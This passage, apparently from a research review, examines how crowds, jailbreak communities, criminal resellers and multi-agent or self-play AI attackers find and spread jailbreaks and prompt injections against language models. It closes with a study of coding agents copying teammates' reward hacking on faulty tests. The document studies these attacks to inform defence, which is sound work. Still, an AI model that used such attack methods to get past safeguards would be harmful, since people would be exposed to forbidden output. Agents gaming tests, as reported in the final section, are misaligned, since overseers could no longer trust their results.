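The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

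Dziemian and colleagues suggest that strong safety training stops the simpler attacks, and that the ones that get past it exploit weaknesses common to many models. The figures fit this explanation, but the sample included only 44 attacks that had first succeeded against Opus 4.5. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately for each model. Some attacks also failed when retried on the model they had originally broken.

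If the pattern holds, a group should not divide its time evenly between models. An hour on an easy model will produce more successful attacks, but many of them won't work on other models, while the rare attack that breaks the hardest model may also break most of the others. An attacker who can collect other people's finds would therefore gain most from the few that worked on robust models.

Transfer also inflates pooled totals, because two people who independently find the same weakness on different models count as two successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but slightly reworded copies remained. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, but much of that rise could have come from people reusing methods that already worked rather than finding new ones. For several models the count climbed more steeply for a while,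 and the organisers think this may have happened when someone found an effective strategy and kept reusing it.

### A few experts or many hands?

A small share of the participants made most of the finds in these contests. In the prompt injection contest, the top 50 of 464 participants (11%) accounted for about 88% of the successes. One person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical attacks. That family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

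The top 50 also made about 88% of the attempts, which suggests that persistence explains much of the concentration of successes. If they had been far more skilled than everyone else, their share of the successes should have been clearly larger than their share of the attempts. Skill may still have mattered, because the top 50 by successes and the top 50 by attempts may not be the same people. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

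The other 414 participants contributed about 12% of the successes, or roughly 1,000. The published totals do not show how many scenarios would have stayed unbroken without these participants, so it is unclear whether they mattered. They could have added nothing new or supplied the only success against some of the hardest combinations of model and scenario.

In Anthropic's public test, success was much rarer. Four of the 339 entrants passed all the levels, and one of those found the universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had instead invited 50 of the 339 at random, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the four, and only a 15% chance of including the entrant with the universal jailbreak. With a single tester chosen at random, the chance of picking that entrant would have been about 0.3%. These figures assume that the same people would have succeeded in any case, but they suggest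 that an open contest can be useful even if nearly everyone in it fails, because the organisers do not need to know in advance who the best testers are.

The later bounty rounds show a similar imbalance in hours. Cunningham and colleagues count a *high-risk vulnerability* when an attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the version of the classifiers intended for production and found one such vulnerability. Its discoverer reported 30 hours of work, less than 2% of the total. The other hours are still evidence that the system resisted many other approaches.

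Organisers might not need a crowd if they could identify the experts beforehand. Anthropic tried to select skilled testers for its invited test by having a language model grade applicants' answers about their experience, effort and ethics. Most of the people it invited had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. They found no universal jailbreak, though that may have been mainly because the prototype was strict.

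A more telling case involved a version of the classifiers that needed less compute and checked conversations in two stages. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries against it and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, but no method that got the model to answer all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

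So a large, well-paid crowd can miss what a few specialists find. The footnote doesn't say how many experts there were or how long they worked, and they may have had better access as well as better tools, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that enough bounty hunters will find whatever a determined adversary could.

Most contestants contribute little to the most important finds, and a small group of the right people could probably reproduce most of those finds. But it is hard to know who the right people are for a new target. In the Nasr contest, even the best of the three people who tried every scenario needed others to cover about a quarter of them.

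### How prizes discourage sharing

Contest organisers often forbid entrants to share what they find. Gray Swan, which hosted the prompt injection contest, tells participants not to discuss or share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes, unless a particular challenge allows it. The rules for an earlier contest, described in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, kept submissions private until 30 days after the event. The platform's general rules also ban automated tools and require participants to write every submission by hand.

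These rules are reasonable for a competition because they stop people from winning with someone else's work, and presumably also keep working attacks from spreading. But they remove two of the main advantages of an organised adversary, communication and automation. A contest under such rules can't show what entrants would find if they worked together and used good software.

Prizes discourage sharing even where the rules don't mention it. In Anthropic's public test, the two main prizes went to the first entrant to pass all levels and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anyone who posted a promising method on the second-to-last day could have helped a rival win $20,000. Nasr and colleagues paid $14,600 to the seven highest scorers and another $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Competitors could "steal" the $200 by finding a shorter attack, so anyone who shared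 theirs would have been more likely to lose the money.

People can still cooperate within a team. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early prompt-hacking contest in which competitors solved nine of the ten challenges in the first few days, and nobody solved the tenth. Some teams built their own software for sharing attempts among members and testing them in bulk. A two-person team found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public test. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one of the pair, Salia Asanova, credited "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts". Their success is only an anecdote, since plenty of other teams may have failed. Organisers could easily learn more by recording who enters as a team and comparing teams with solo entrants of similar experience.

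Prizes also affect what people look for. Nasr and colleagues gave higher scores to shorter attacks, which encouraged contestants to polish a method that already worked rather than try to break another scenario. In Anthropic's invited test, an answer earned money once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue. For later rounds, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for narrower ones and added a bonus for more detailed answers. Each change probably led participants to look for different types of attack, so when they find none of a given type, the rewards can be part of the reason, as well as the strength of the safeguards.

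Other payments bring in more people, who may try unusual approaches. The *Agent Red Teaming* contest offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to achieve a successful attack. Such payments do little to test the hardest targets if newcomers can earn them by attacking the easiest ones.

Organisers can delay sharing without preventing it. The *Challenge Rules* of AIcrowd, another contest platform, included a plan to publish all submissions after the competition, with personal details removed. Entrants in a later contest could then build on them, even though the original entrants had worked separately. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious, publishing only 95 attacks on one open model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes.

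That contest is now a recurring series, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and through August 2026. Regular entrants can carry their experience from one round to the next, but developers receive much more of the data. Defenders may therefore learn faster from such a series than entrants do, at least as long as entrants keep to the rules.

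## How do jailbreak communities find and spread exploits?

Members of online jailbreak communities post their methods for others to copy, while contest entrants usually keep theirs to themselves until the prizes are awarded. The communities meet on forums such as Reddit, on Discord servers and on websites that collect *prompts*, the texts that users give to a model. They are the largest communicating groups that researchers can observe. An *exploit* here is a written jailbreak or prompt injection that others can reuse. The most detailed measurements of how exploits spread come from 2023 and concern models that are now obsolete.

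### Who takes part

In *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

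Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses, and many enjoyed the attention a good post attracted. A few did it for a living or hoped to. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Members of jailbreak communities learned mainly by reading and adapting each other's examples. One interviewee described group chats in which somebody posted something strange and others adopted or varied the idea. The same interviewee estimated that the active core on Twitter was "maybe at most like a dozen people". Bloggers helped to spread other people's jailbreaks by collecting and explaining them. Even professional red teamers built their toolkits from what people posted on Twitter. But most interviewees did not systematically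 record their prompts or results, so other members probably never heard about many of the failed attempts.

Inie and colleagues call this a team effort, though interviews can't show how much less the same people would have found alone. They also interviewed only people who share their work openly and said they meant no harm, so the interviews provide little information about people who attack models for profit or keep their methods secret.

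### From a first post to a family of versions

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured what such communities produced in their first year. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the labels users had given their own posts.

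To find versions of the same exploit, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but each is a set of similar prompts, not a group of people.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

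These figures suggest that discovering an exploit and spreading it are different kinds of work. One person can write the first version in an afternoon, but many people have to revise it and pass it on for it to grow into a large family. The figures don't prove that people wrote the first versions alone, though. The first public post may have followed weeks of discussion in a private chat, and Shen and colleagues may not have found the earliest version.

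It is also unclear how much the revisions improved the exploits. Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on GPT-3.5, using 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics. They then tested 129 prompts from smaller families. Prompts from large families got an answer in 68.5% of attempts on average, compared with 64.4% for those from small families. The difference was bigger among the best prompts. Of the 55 prompts from large families, 15 (27%) succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 16 of the 129 others (12%). Revision may have made the popular prompts better, or people may have spread the ones that already worked.

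Records from an online game show the copying more directly. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attacks from Tensor Trust, a game in which each player has a simulated bank account guarded by a language model. Players try to break into other accounts with prompt injections, and they can read every attack made on their own account. Chen and colleagues compared the attacks each player had received with similar ones circulating at the same time that had not reached that player.

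Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, sending them to somebody else within a week. They used only 0.03% of the comparison attacks, so very little of this reuse was coincidence. Most of it came from players who were already attacking others, not newcomers. Among successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. That figure may understate the copying, because a reworded version counted as a new text.

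Players reused near-misses about as rarely as clear failures. A group that does this may waste some of its best leads. However, players may have reworked the near-misses instead of repeating them word for word, and the game rewarded attacks more directly than a forum does.

### What ordinary users invent

Some people invent jailbreaks without joining a community. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two large logs of chatbot conversations in which nobody had asked the users to break the models. They selected 16,854 prompts that seemed harmful and adversarial, and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each. GPT-4 labelled 105,438 uses of tactics, which the team's software grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. The same method found 510 distinct tactics in a collection of 666 shared jailbreak prompts.

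The ordinary chats contained about 11 times as many distinct tactics as the shared collection, but the sample had 25 times as many prompts. The number of tactics per prompt was almost the same (6.3 in the chats and 6.6 in the shared collection). The results therefore show that a very large crowd of ordinary users together produces a huge number of tactics, but not that these users are individually more inventive than members of jailbreak communities. The exact count depends on how similar two tactics must be before software treats them as one.

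Jiang and colleagues then had a language model write new attacks that combined tactics from different users, who never had to communicate with each other. They measured how often it could find one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks on a target within 30 tries. Against GPT-4, the average over those five goals was 60%, compared with 45% for an established method in which a model revises its own attacks. The two methods differed in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the idea that partial finds become more useful when combined.

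A larger study offers some evidence that jailbreak crowds are not becoming ever more sophisticated. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined data from 2.2 million conversations, including some from red-teaming events at hacker conferences. Jailbreak attempts differed very little from ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and specialised groups differed little from the general public. In the one dataset that allowed a comparison over time, users' messages stayed about as complex and as toxic as before, while the models' replies became less toxic.

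However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a successful one if it rated the reply as toxic too. This misses polite jailbreaks and includes abusive messages that aren't jailbreak attempts. The measures also describe the language of an attack rather than its ingenuity, and a clever attack may be simply worded. The results support the interviewees' impression that almost anyone can try a jailbreak, but they are weak evidence of a limit on how good jailbreaks can get.

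### From one platform to another

In 2023, exploits usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues found that they reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest and most widespread family of exploits first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and versions reached other forums and Discord about a month later. A developer who monitored only the websites would have left attackers about three weeks to use an exploit before discovering it.

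Exploits from Discord tended to spread more slowly. One family took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Members of a group may therefore share exploits freely with each other while trying to hide them from outsiders.

The pattern changed within the year. From September 2023, websites supplied about three-quarters or more of the jailbreak prompts, and two of the large families appeared on only one website. The 23-day lag is an average for a particular period, so it can't be assumed to apply to exploits today.

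*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) covered a later period, January to May 2025. The team's software monitored Reddit, Discord, Twitter, specialist security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 198 exploits. Discord was the first source of 85 (42.9%), but this share depends partly on which channels the software could read and how often it checked them. The study can't show whether exploits still take weeks to spread, because the team collected only a single snapshot and its diagram of an exploit moving between platforms is a hypothetical example.

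### How well does the average shared exploit work?

Gasmi and colleagues tested the exploits on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 71 ways of rewriting each prompt and found low success rates on every platform.

| First source | Exploits | Share of tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% |

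Overall, 2.0% of the tests succeeded, which is not the same as 2% of the exploits working. With 71 versions and nine models, each exploit went through 639 tests and succeeded in about 13 of them on average. That average could mean that all 198 exploits succeeded about 13 times each, or that four succeeded in every test and the other 194 in none.

A second set of figures in the paper covers 22,152 results, about 14% of which were successes. Because 22,152 is exactly one-ninth of the 199,368 tests that the team reports, each result probably combines the tests on all nine models and counts as a success if the exploit worked on any of them. If so, a given version of an exploit had about a one in seven chance of working on at least one model.

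A shared exploit picked at random, rewritten at random and tried once on a random model will therefore almost certainly fail. But real attackers can read the comments, try several exploits and keep the one that works, so the low average success rate doesn't limit how well the best exploit in the collection can work for them.

Gasmi and colleagues attribute Discord's higher success rate to members refining attacks together in real time, but they did not measure collaboration. Discord's lead also depended on the target. Against Anthropic's models, exploits from Discord succeeded in 3.9% of tests and those from GitHub in 0.9%. Against OpenAI's models, Discord's rate was 1.6%, slightly below GitHub's 1.8%. Users of the two platforms favoured different types of attack, which could explain these differences even if collaboration had no effect.

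### Patches and second lives

Once an exploit is public, developers can collect it too. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 released in 2023 and measured how often the model answered the same questions without a jailbreak.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from large families | Prompts from small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
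| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the model readily answered questions on some of the "forbidden" topics, such as political lobbying. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with an old jailbreak than without one. It even refused simple sums when one of these prompts came first, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

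Less popular exploits survived slightly better. Three of the 129 prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord. The best prompt from a large family succeeded only 47.7% of the time. This gives people a reason to keep a good exploit quiet, although the small families may have survived because they used different methods, not because fewer people knew about them.

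The patch also stopped particular wordings more effectively than the ideas behind them. When Shen and colleagues reworded the popular prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Community members can therefore build new exploits from blocked ones and divide the work of testing them.

Seeing a successful attack in the Tensor Trust game led players to copy it and also helped them block it. Victims who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks on those players then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

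*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly shared exploits change by testing a detector, a program that tries to recognise jailbreaks before they reach the model. The data consisted of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the team retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed about 0.3% over the period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining it on correct labels from people did no better.

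Retraining the detector worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones. The detector did much worse on two types of computer-generated attack it had never seen, catching only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful output. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could also get the model to answer other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%. So retraining can keep up with a community that revises familiar exploits, but it may fail when someone discovers a new kind.

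The slow rate of change is partly due to how Piet and colleagues built their data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation based on 76 exploits and the votes they had received on a website. Half of the simulated users were novices who tended to choose popular exploits, and half were experienced users who followed the ones gaining votes. These rules are plausible, but nobody observed which exploits real users chose. The team also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

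Another 900 jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. Piet's team checked its 2,674 entries by hand and found that only 938 were universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-playing stories meant to produce explicit content. Raw counts of shared "jailbreaks" therefore overstate how many exploits would be useful for many kinds of harm.

### Selling access

Buyers can use an exploit without understanding how it works. In 2023, Shen and colleagues noticed that some users were combining jailbreak prompts with models and offering them as a service on websites, which online communities helped to promote.

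A more criminal example comes from a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, all of them belonged to a network the company calls Storm-2139. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had also located two members in the United States but had not named them.

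Microsoft alleges that members gathered customers' login details from public sources, used them to access AI services and altered what the services would do. It says they then resold access, with instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* says the scheme used its Azure OpenAI Service to generate, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

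The network divided the work among "creators", who built the tools, "providers", who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and "users", who made the images. Microsoft's chart of the members it had traced shows only two creators, with more providers and users. If the chart is representative, a couple of people did the technical work and the rest of the network spread its use. The case does not show that the group was better than a lone tester at finding weaknesses, and the product relied on stolen logins as much as on any way around the safeguards.

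Selling also made the network easier to disrupt because it required a website, which Microsoft seized under a court order, and channels where members could talk, which Microsoft monitored. After the court unsealed the legal filings in January 2025, some members began to blame each other, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users, but such an accusation is poor evidence of the network's size.

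### Groups that researchers cannot see

A group that uses an exploit without selling or posting it may leave no public trace. Even less secretive groups are becoming harder to study. *r/ChatGPT*, a large Reddit forum, was one of Shen and colleagues' sources. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the forum's content in March 2023 to 0.4% in the later period. Users may have lost interest, found that jailbreaks no longer worked, or moved elsewhere. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak (PiunikaWeb, 2025), which had supplied more jailbreaks to the 2023 collection than any other Reddit forum.

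Private groups existed from the start. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mentioned an invitation-only Slack workspace for professional red teamers. The Discord servers that Shen and colleagues studied also required an invitation, but the team found them through a public directory and would have missed any whose owners did not want strangers to find them. Gasmi and colleagues covered only public, English-language sources.

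Gasmi's team devised a risk scale from 0 to 100, and no exploit scored above 47. The team infers that the most dangerous exploits probably stay in private or criminal groups. That may be true, but the scale would understate their danger anyway. A third of the initial score depends on how widely a community has adopted an exploit, so one that nobody had shared could score at most 66, just below the threshold for high risk.

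The published success rates therefore describe exploits that people chose to share or failed to keep private. The family that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit shows that some secrets eventually get out, but there is no comparable record of those that don't. Statistical methods can estimate how many exploits a search has missed only if each one had some chance of being found, and a group that keeps its exploits secret can reduce that chance almost to zero.

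## Do several AI attackers working together beat one?

Researchers can't watch a secretive group of human attackers, but they can build a group of AI agents, log every message, and repeat the task with a single agent. This lets them separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra effort, though few experiments do so properly. Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that groups of agents usually process more text than a lone agent, so a better result may only reflect more computing.

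### Three ways to organise a group

In the simplest design, several agents work in parallel and share nothing. Each has its own *context* (the text that a model can take into account at one time) and sees only its instructions and the target's replies to its own attempts. A program or another model then picks the best result. The agents are a pooled crowd, so the pooling formula applies, with the same warning about independence.

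Another design divides the work between specialists. A planner might break the job into steps, other agents carry them out, and a reviewer comments on the results. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares five automated jailbreak methods. One of them, X-Teaming, uses separate agents to plan, carry out and improve an attack. Each specialist can concentrate on one task, but it has only the information that the others pass on.

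Agents can also record what worked in a shared memory, which later agents read before they start, much as people read a jailbreak forum. A lone agent can keep a memory too. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes one that attacks AI coding assistants, stores its successes and draws on them in later cases. So if a group with a memory beats a lone agent without one, the memory alone may explain the difference.

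### A trial on a practice network

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared these designs most directly in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They tested one agent, parallel agents with isolated contexts, and a team whose members could message each other. In both group designs, a primary agent decided how many helpers to start. The agents attacked computer networks, not the safeguards of other models.

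The main task was Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 "flags", pieces of text that prove an attacker has broken into a particular part. The agents received a range of network addresses and standard hacking tools, and had about eight hours. These are the best results with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the trial:

| Design | Verified flags (of 27) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
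| One agent | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Parallel agents, isolated | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Communicating team | 14 | 8 h 16 min |

The team collected 19 flags, but it had looked up published solutions to the exercise. The researchers could verify only 14 as real break-ins and concluded that the team had no proven advantage.

The time limits were roughly equal, but several agents working for eight hours can do more than one agent can. The groups therefore probably did more total work, and they still found no more than the lone agent did. The paper doesn't report what any of the attackers cost to run. The table also shows only the best run for each design, and a lucky or broken run could easily change the order. The choice of model made a bigger difference. With the older Claude Opus 4.5, a lone agent found eight flags and parallel agents found six.

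Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless used the communicating team in their later experiments. In one table, they give its better results in earlier sessions on two larger networks as the reason, but the table doesn't list which design each session used. On one of the networks, the attackers took over between 3 and 16 machines per session, and the best session was also by far the longest, at 22 hours. The extra time could explain the difference, so it is hard to credit teamwork.

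The paper does give costs for agents that defended a network. On a simulated network of 30 machines, a separate defender on each machine stopped the attacker from taking any flags, at a total cost of $63. A single defender with access to every machine got the same result for $1.31. A single defender isn't always much cheaper, though, because with a smaller model the two arrangements cost almost the same ($2.15 and $2.05). Both arrangements also worked by making every server unreachable, which few real companies could tolerate. Still, the comparison illustrates a weakness of isolated agents, which is that each one has to work out the same solution again when every part of a job needs the same treatment.

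Groups may handle long jobs better than a single agent. In sessions of more than eight hours, an agent's history nearly filled its context, and the software replaced older text with summaries. The summaries left out passwords and discoveries, so the agent repeated work. Helper agents could each hold part of the history in their own contexts. However, the researchers reduced the problem more simply by having the agent save its findings to files.

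### A team that reorganises itself

*Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a jailbreaking team that can change its own organisation. The system represents the team as a diagram that specifies each agent's duties, the order in which the agents work and what each one receives. After every round, a controller, also a language model, reviews the target's reply, a judge's verdict, the remaining budget and a record of what each agent received and produced.

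The controller can then leave the team as it is, rewrite an agent's instructions, or restructure the team by adding agents or changing who receives what. For example, if the controller finds in the record that a reviewer wrote useful comments but the agent preparing the next attempt never got them, it can add the missing link. It can also lock the organisation, so that the team carries on attacking without consulting the controller again.

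The team trained the controller on two kinds of examples. The first taught it to make valid changes. To create the second, the team tried several decisions from the same starting point, ran each one five times, and kept the decision that led to more successes or lower cost.

In the main test, Xing and colleagues used 159 harmful requests, with three runs per request for each of six combinations of attacking and target models. The controller, attackers, target and judge shared a limit of 8 million *tokens* per run. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A run counted as a success if the judge accepted any answer within that limit.

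The new system's success rate was 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points higher than that of EvoSynth, the most successful rival method, and it used 35.6% to 37.3% fewer tokens. The smallest gain amounts to about seven runs out of 477, and the paper reports no margins of error, so that gain could easily be due to chance. But the new system did better than EvoSynth in every comparison, and the token savings are large.

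EvoSynth is itself an elaborate system that evolves attack programs. Beating it shows that some forms of coordination are better than others, which doesn't settle whether a team beats one agent. Other results from the paper's main combination of models come closer to that question:

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which refines one prompt repeatedly | 68.5% | 2.45 million |
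| Team with an untrained controller | 75.0% | 4.85 million |
| Team that never changes | 77.8% | 4.15 million |
| Team that can change only its instructions | 80.2% | 3.90 million |
| Full system | 84.5% | 3.35 million |

PAIR, the nearest thing here to a lone attacker, did 16 points worse than the full system. Both methods had the same token allowance but did not use it equally, and some of the gap may come from PAIR stopping early. Nine-tenths of PAIR's runs ended within 5.4 million tokens, even though 31.5% of its runs failed. At least two-thirds of the failed runs must therefore have stopped with 2.6 million tokens or more unused.

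The comparisons between teams are more convincing. The full system beat the unchanging team by 6.7 points and used fewer tokens, so its advantage did not come from a bigger budget during the attack. The untrained controller did worse than making no changes, so reorganising does not help by itself. Locking the organisation cut token use by about a fifth and barely changed the success rate (84.5% with locking, 84.3% without).

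These figures leave out development. Xing and colleagues used 12.4 billion tokens to collect training examples and prepare the system, more than the roughly 9.9 billion used in all six main tests. Training the controller also took 18.5 hours of computing on specialised chips. PAIR needed no such preparation. An organised adversary could spread this work over thousands of attacks, but doing it would make little sense for someone who wants a single answer.

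### One attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI put its effort into a single attacker, GPT-Red, a model trained mainly to find prompt injections. The company announced it in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how they trained it by *self-play*, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other.

Each round begins with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plant text. GPT-Red receives a forbidden goal and tests draft attacks on the defending model before submitting a final one. A check rejects attacks that change anything a real outsider could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour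 more likely. As defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight. The range of defenders therefore gave GPT-Red some of the variety that a group of attackers might provide.

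A single attacker can take a lot of computing to train. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the company's recent production models.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the human prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). This probably doesn't show that one AI agent easily beat a crowd of several hundred people.

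The 13% matches neither way of counting the contest's results. It is higher than the success rate per attempt against any model, but far below the share of scenarios that the crowd broke, which was 35% even for the most robust model. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate, so the 13% may be how often a typical attack from a selected set of human attacks worked. If so, the comparison is between one human attack and one GPT-Red attack that had already been through several drafts. By the pooling formula, at least one of 13 independent attacks with a 13% chance each would also succeed 84% of the time.

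GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1. Its success rate also depends heavily on the target. In the same contest setting, it was below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks.

Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red teamers, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss. The contest supplied the scenarios and goals, so it tested how well GPT-Red could attack a given weak point, not whether it could find one that nobody had listed.

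Another experiment in the paper is more useful for comparing groups with individuals. The team gave an attacking model that lacked GPT-Red's training a fixed number of queries to a target. In one version, the model made independent attempts, like parallel agents that share nothing. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the second version succeeded on a larger share of the test cases, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased.

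Agents that work in parallel without sharing results are at a disadvantage to a lone agent with enough time to make the same number of attempts, because the lone agent can learn from every failure. Each isolated agent can learn only from its own failures, and if it makes just one attempt, it has no earlier failure to learn from.

But memory alone was not enough on harder targets. The team gave GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from one task to another. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept going. The evidence is limited, since the results average only three runs per model, but it suggests that a better attacker can gain more from the same memory.

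### When sharing spreads cheating

A shared record can spread bad habits as well as good methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents were solving programming problems, not attacking other models, and Vaid looked at whether they would cheat to pass a test.

Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

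When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Not all of this difference came from the teammate's example. The team instructions also said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. In a later experiment that kept the instructions the same, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

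Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, possibly because the record still contained a program that passed the test. Honest agents could help by posting warnings, especially before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

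Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. The spread also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

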